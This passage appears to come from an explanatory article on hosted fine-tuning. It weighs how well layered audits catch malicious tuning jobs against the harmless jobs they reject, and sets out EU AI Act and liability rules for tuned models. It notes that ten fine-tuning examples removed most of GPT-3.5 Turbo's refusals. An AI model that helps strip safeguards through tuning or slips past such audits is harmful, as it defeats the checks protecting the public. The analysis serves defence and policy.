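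A second check can also add false alarms. If two independent checks each wrongly flag 1% of harmless jobs and either can block a job, the provider turns away about 199 honest customers instead of 100. If the provider blocks a job only when both checks flag it, it turns away about one, but two checks that each catch 56.2% of malicious jobs would then stop only six of the 20. Requiring both flags would probably do little for customers such as Ayala, whose violent examples are likely to trigger both checks.

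A provider can also use a cheap first check to choose which jobs get an expensive second one. With a looser threshold, one $1 audit caught 40.4% of attacks at a 5% false positive rate. Of 10,000 jobs, it would flag about 499 harmless ones and eight of the 20 malicious ones. Running all eleven audits on the flagged jobs would cost about $5,600, for a total of under $16,000, and the provider could catch at most eight malicious jobs. Running all eleven on every job would cost $110,000 and catch about ten.

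### Who is legally responsible for a tuned model

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, normally the company that develops it and puts it on the market. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a customer who tunes the model as the provider of the new version only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (roughly, the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models). The Commission's indicative threshold is tuning that uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original model, so a customer is unlikely to become the provider.

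Customers of closed models usually don't know that figure, so for a model with systemic risk the Commission instead uses a limit of a third of $10^{25}$ operations. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so tuning a model with 100 billion weights in three passes over ten million tokens takes about $1.8\times10^{19}$ operations, less than 1/180,000 of the limit. If a customer exceeds the limit, the duties cover the modification, and for a model with systemic risk they include notifying the Commission.

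The amount of computation used in fine-tuning is a poor measure of damage to safety, since ten examples were enough to undo most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals. The guidelines partly allow for this, because the one-third rule is only "indicative" and the underlying test mentions systemic risk. The European Commission's *General FAQ* presents the rule more firmly, as the circumstance in which a modifier becomes a provider. Neither text is binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means.

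For hosted fine-tuning, a footnote in the guidelines may matter more than the threshold. The European Commission writes that it will judge case by case whether the original provider or the customer made a modification, and that control of the weights may be an important factor, for example in "fine-tuning via API". It also treats later development by the original provider as part of the same model's life. If the model has systemic risk, the provider must keep assessing and reducing that risk throughout. A company that tunes its own model on its own machines and keeps the weights would therefore struggle to argue that the result is entirely the customer's responsibility. A company like Thinking Machines can argue this more easily when the customer downloads the weights. When AWS or Microsoft hosts another developer's model, the company that controls the tuned weights isn't the original provider,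 and the guidelines don't resolve that case.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. These include GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, both of which OpenAI will have retired by then.

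The guidelines don't cover liability, so they don't determine who compensates someone harmed by a tuned model. New EU product rules do cover it, and they hold makers of software and AI systems strictly liable, so a victim needn't prove negligence. They apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and Product Law Perspective (2026) adds that they can also apply to an older product if it is substantially modified later. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control can be liable too, according to Goodwin's *EU Updates its Product Liability Regime* (2025). That description seems to fit a customer who downloads a model and tunes it privately, much more than one who tunes it on the provider's machines under the provider's checks.

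Under these rules, a provider risks more by letting a harmful model through than by blocking a harmless one. A victim may be able to sue the provider and the Commission may be able to fine it, while a wrongly rejected customer mostly just gets a refund. Providers will therefore probably reject too much, unless their honest customers can easily switch to another provider.
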